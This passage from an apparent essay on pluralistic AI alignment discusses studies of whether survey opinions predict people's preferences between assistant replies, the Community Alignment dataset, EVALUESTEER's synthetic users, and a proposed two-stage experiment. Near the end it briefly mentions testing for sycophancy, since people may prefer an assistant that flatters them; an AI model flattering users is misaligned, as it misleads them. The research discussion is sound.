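Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, ran a much larger study of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. YouGov, a polling company, recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. Every participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for writing help or travel recommendations, and chose among four replies to each. One reply came from a Llama model with no special instructions. The researchers had selected the other three so that two expressed opposite ends of a dimension of values and the third expressed a balanced position.

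Most of the prompts used two dimensions that social scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. In every country, people's average choices clustered around the middle, but a substantial number fell in each of the four corners.

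The researchers then collected replies to the same prompts from 21 leading models. In English, nearly all leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models, which the researchers take to mean that the models served 41% of human preferences. The main analysis leaves out all cases where someone chose the ordinary Llama reply, so it doesn't count people who were content with a default.

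This finding exposes a weakness in the direct method, which is that people, like survey respondents, can choose only among the options they see. When a model wrote four replies to a prompt, 60 to 80% of the sets had no reply with traditional values or no reply with survival values. Asking one model to write four replies representing diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15% to 60%.

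More diverse replies also made preferences easier to learn. Zhang and colleagues trained models towards each end of the two dimensions, using prompts from PRISM and judgments from GPT-4o instead of people. With PRISM's original replies, the trained models beat the untrained ones only about half the time. With the more diverse replies, they won roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons.

The team then released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons built with diverse replies. Its raters are 3,603 annotators hired through a data-labelling company, not the representative sample of 15,000, and 2,215 of them form subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can roughly estimate how opinion divides on each. With ten raters, an even split has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points either way.

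Ratings of replies avoid the need to infer what people want in conversations from their survey answers, but they cover only the prompts whose replies people have rated. An opinion model can make predictions about new questions, but this advantage depends on the second assumption.

### Whether opinions predict preferences between replies

A person who holds an opinion may not want an assistant to repeat it. Suppose that 60% of the public supports a policy and 40% opposes it, and that 80% of each side would prefer a balanced reply to one that takes their own side. Then 12% of the public would prefer a reply in favour and 8% a reply against. An assistant that matched the survey, replying in favour 60% of the time and against 40% of the time, would give people their preferred reply about 10% of the time (0.12 × 0.6 + 0.08 × 0.4). One that always gave the balanced reply would do so 80% of the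 time.

Zhang and colleagues inferred each person's values from the replies that person chose. They had no separate measure of those values, so their results can't show which replies people with strong opinions prefer. Someone with a middle score may have picked balanced replies every time or split their choices between replies at the two ends of the scale.

Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *EVALUESTEER* that neither PRISM nor Community Alignment lets researchers isolate the values behind a person's choice of reply, since the reply's length, warmth and confidence may also affect that choice. They therefore built 288 synthetic users by combining value profiles from the World Values Survey with invented style preferences. They then had reward models, including general language models acting as judges, pick the reply each user would prefer.

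The best models were right just under 75% of the time when they had the user's full profile, which included about 200 statements of values. With only the relevant value and style preferences, accuracy was above 99%, but the test included only conversations on which one strong model was always right. When a user's values pointed to one reply and their style preferences to the other, the models tended to follow style.

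The synthetic users choose by rules that the researchers wrote, so these results don't show how people weigh values against style. They do suggest that a developer can't give a reward model survey answers and assume it will learn which ones matter.

A study could test the second assumption directly by asking the same people for their opinions on issues and their preferences between replies. If anyone has published one, it isn't well known. PRISM comes closest because it surveyed the people who rated its replies, but it asked how they wanted models to behave, not what they thought about issues like immigration or marriage.

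### The experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test both assumptions in two stages. First, a pollster would ask a representative sample ordinary survey questions. Several weeks later, the same people would make requests on those subjects to an assistant, in their own words, and choose among replies that argue for one side or the other, set out both sides, or report how the public divides. The replies would be similar in length and tone, and some participants would repeat their choices later to show how stable those choices are. If people's survey answers predicted their choices little better than the overall popularity of each reply did, a survey-trained model would be of little use as a source of feedback.

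The second stage would compare assistants that share the same starting model:

- one trained on an opinion model's predicted shares
- one trained on the shares that a real survey found
- one trained on a representative sample's ratings of replies
- one with no further training

A new representative sample of people would use pairs of these assistants without knowing which was which, then say which one helped them more and which treated their views more fairly. Comparing the first two assistants would show what is lost by using predictions instead of people's answers. Comparing the second and third would show whether surveys are a good substitute for ratings. The researchers would also repeat the tests of accuracy and sycophancy, since people may prefer an assistant that flatters them.

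The requests should come from real use, but a random thousand WildChat conversations would include only about 33 on politics and three in which the user stated a political opinion. The researchers would have to include far more of both kinds and then weight the results to reflect ordinary use. About 800 people would be enough to detect a 55 to 45 preference between two assistants, but measuring the preferences of Republicans or Hindus as precisely would take about 800 people from each group.

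The second stage would be expensive, but the first would cost a pollster with a standing panel relatively little, because its members have already given their opinions and would only need to choose between replies.
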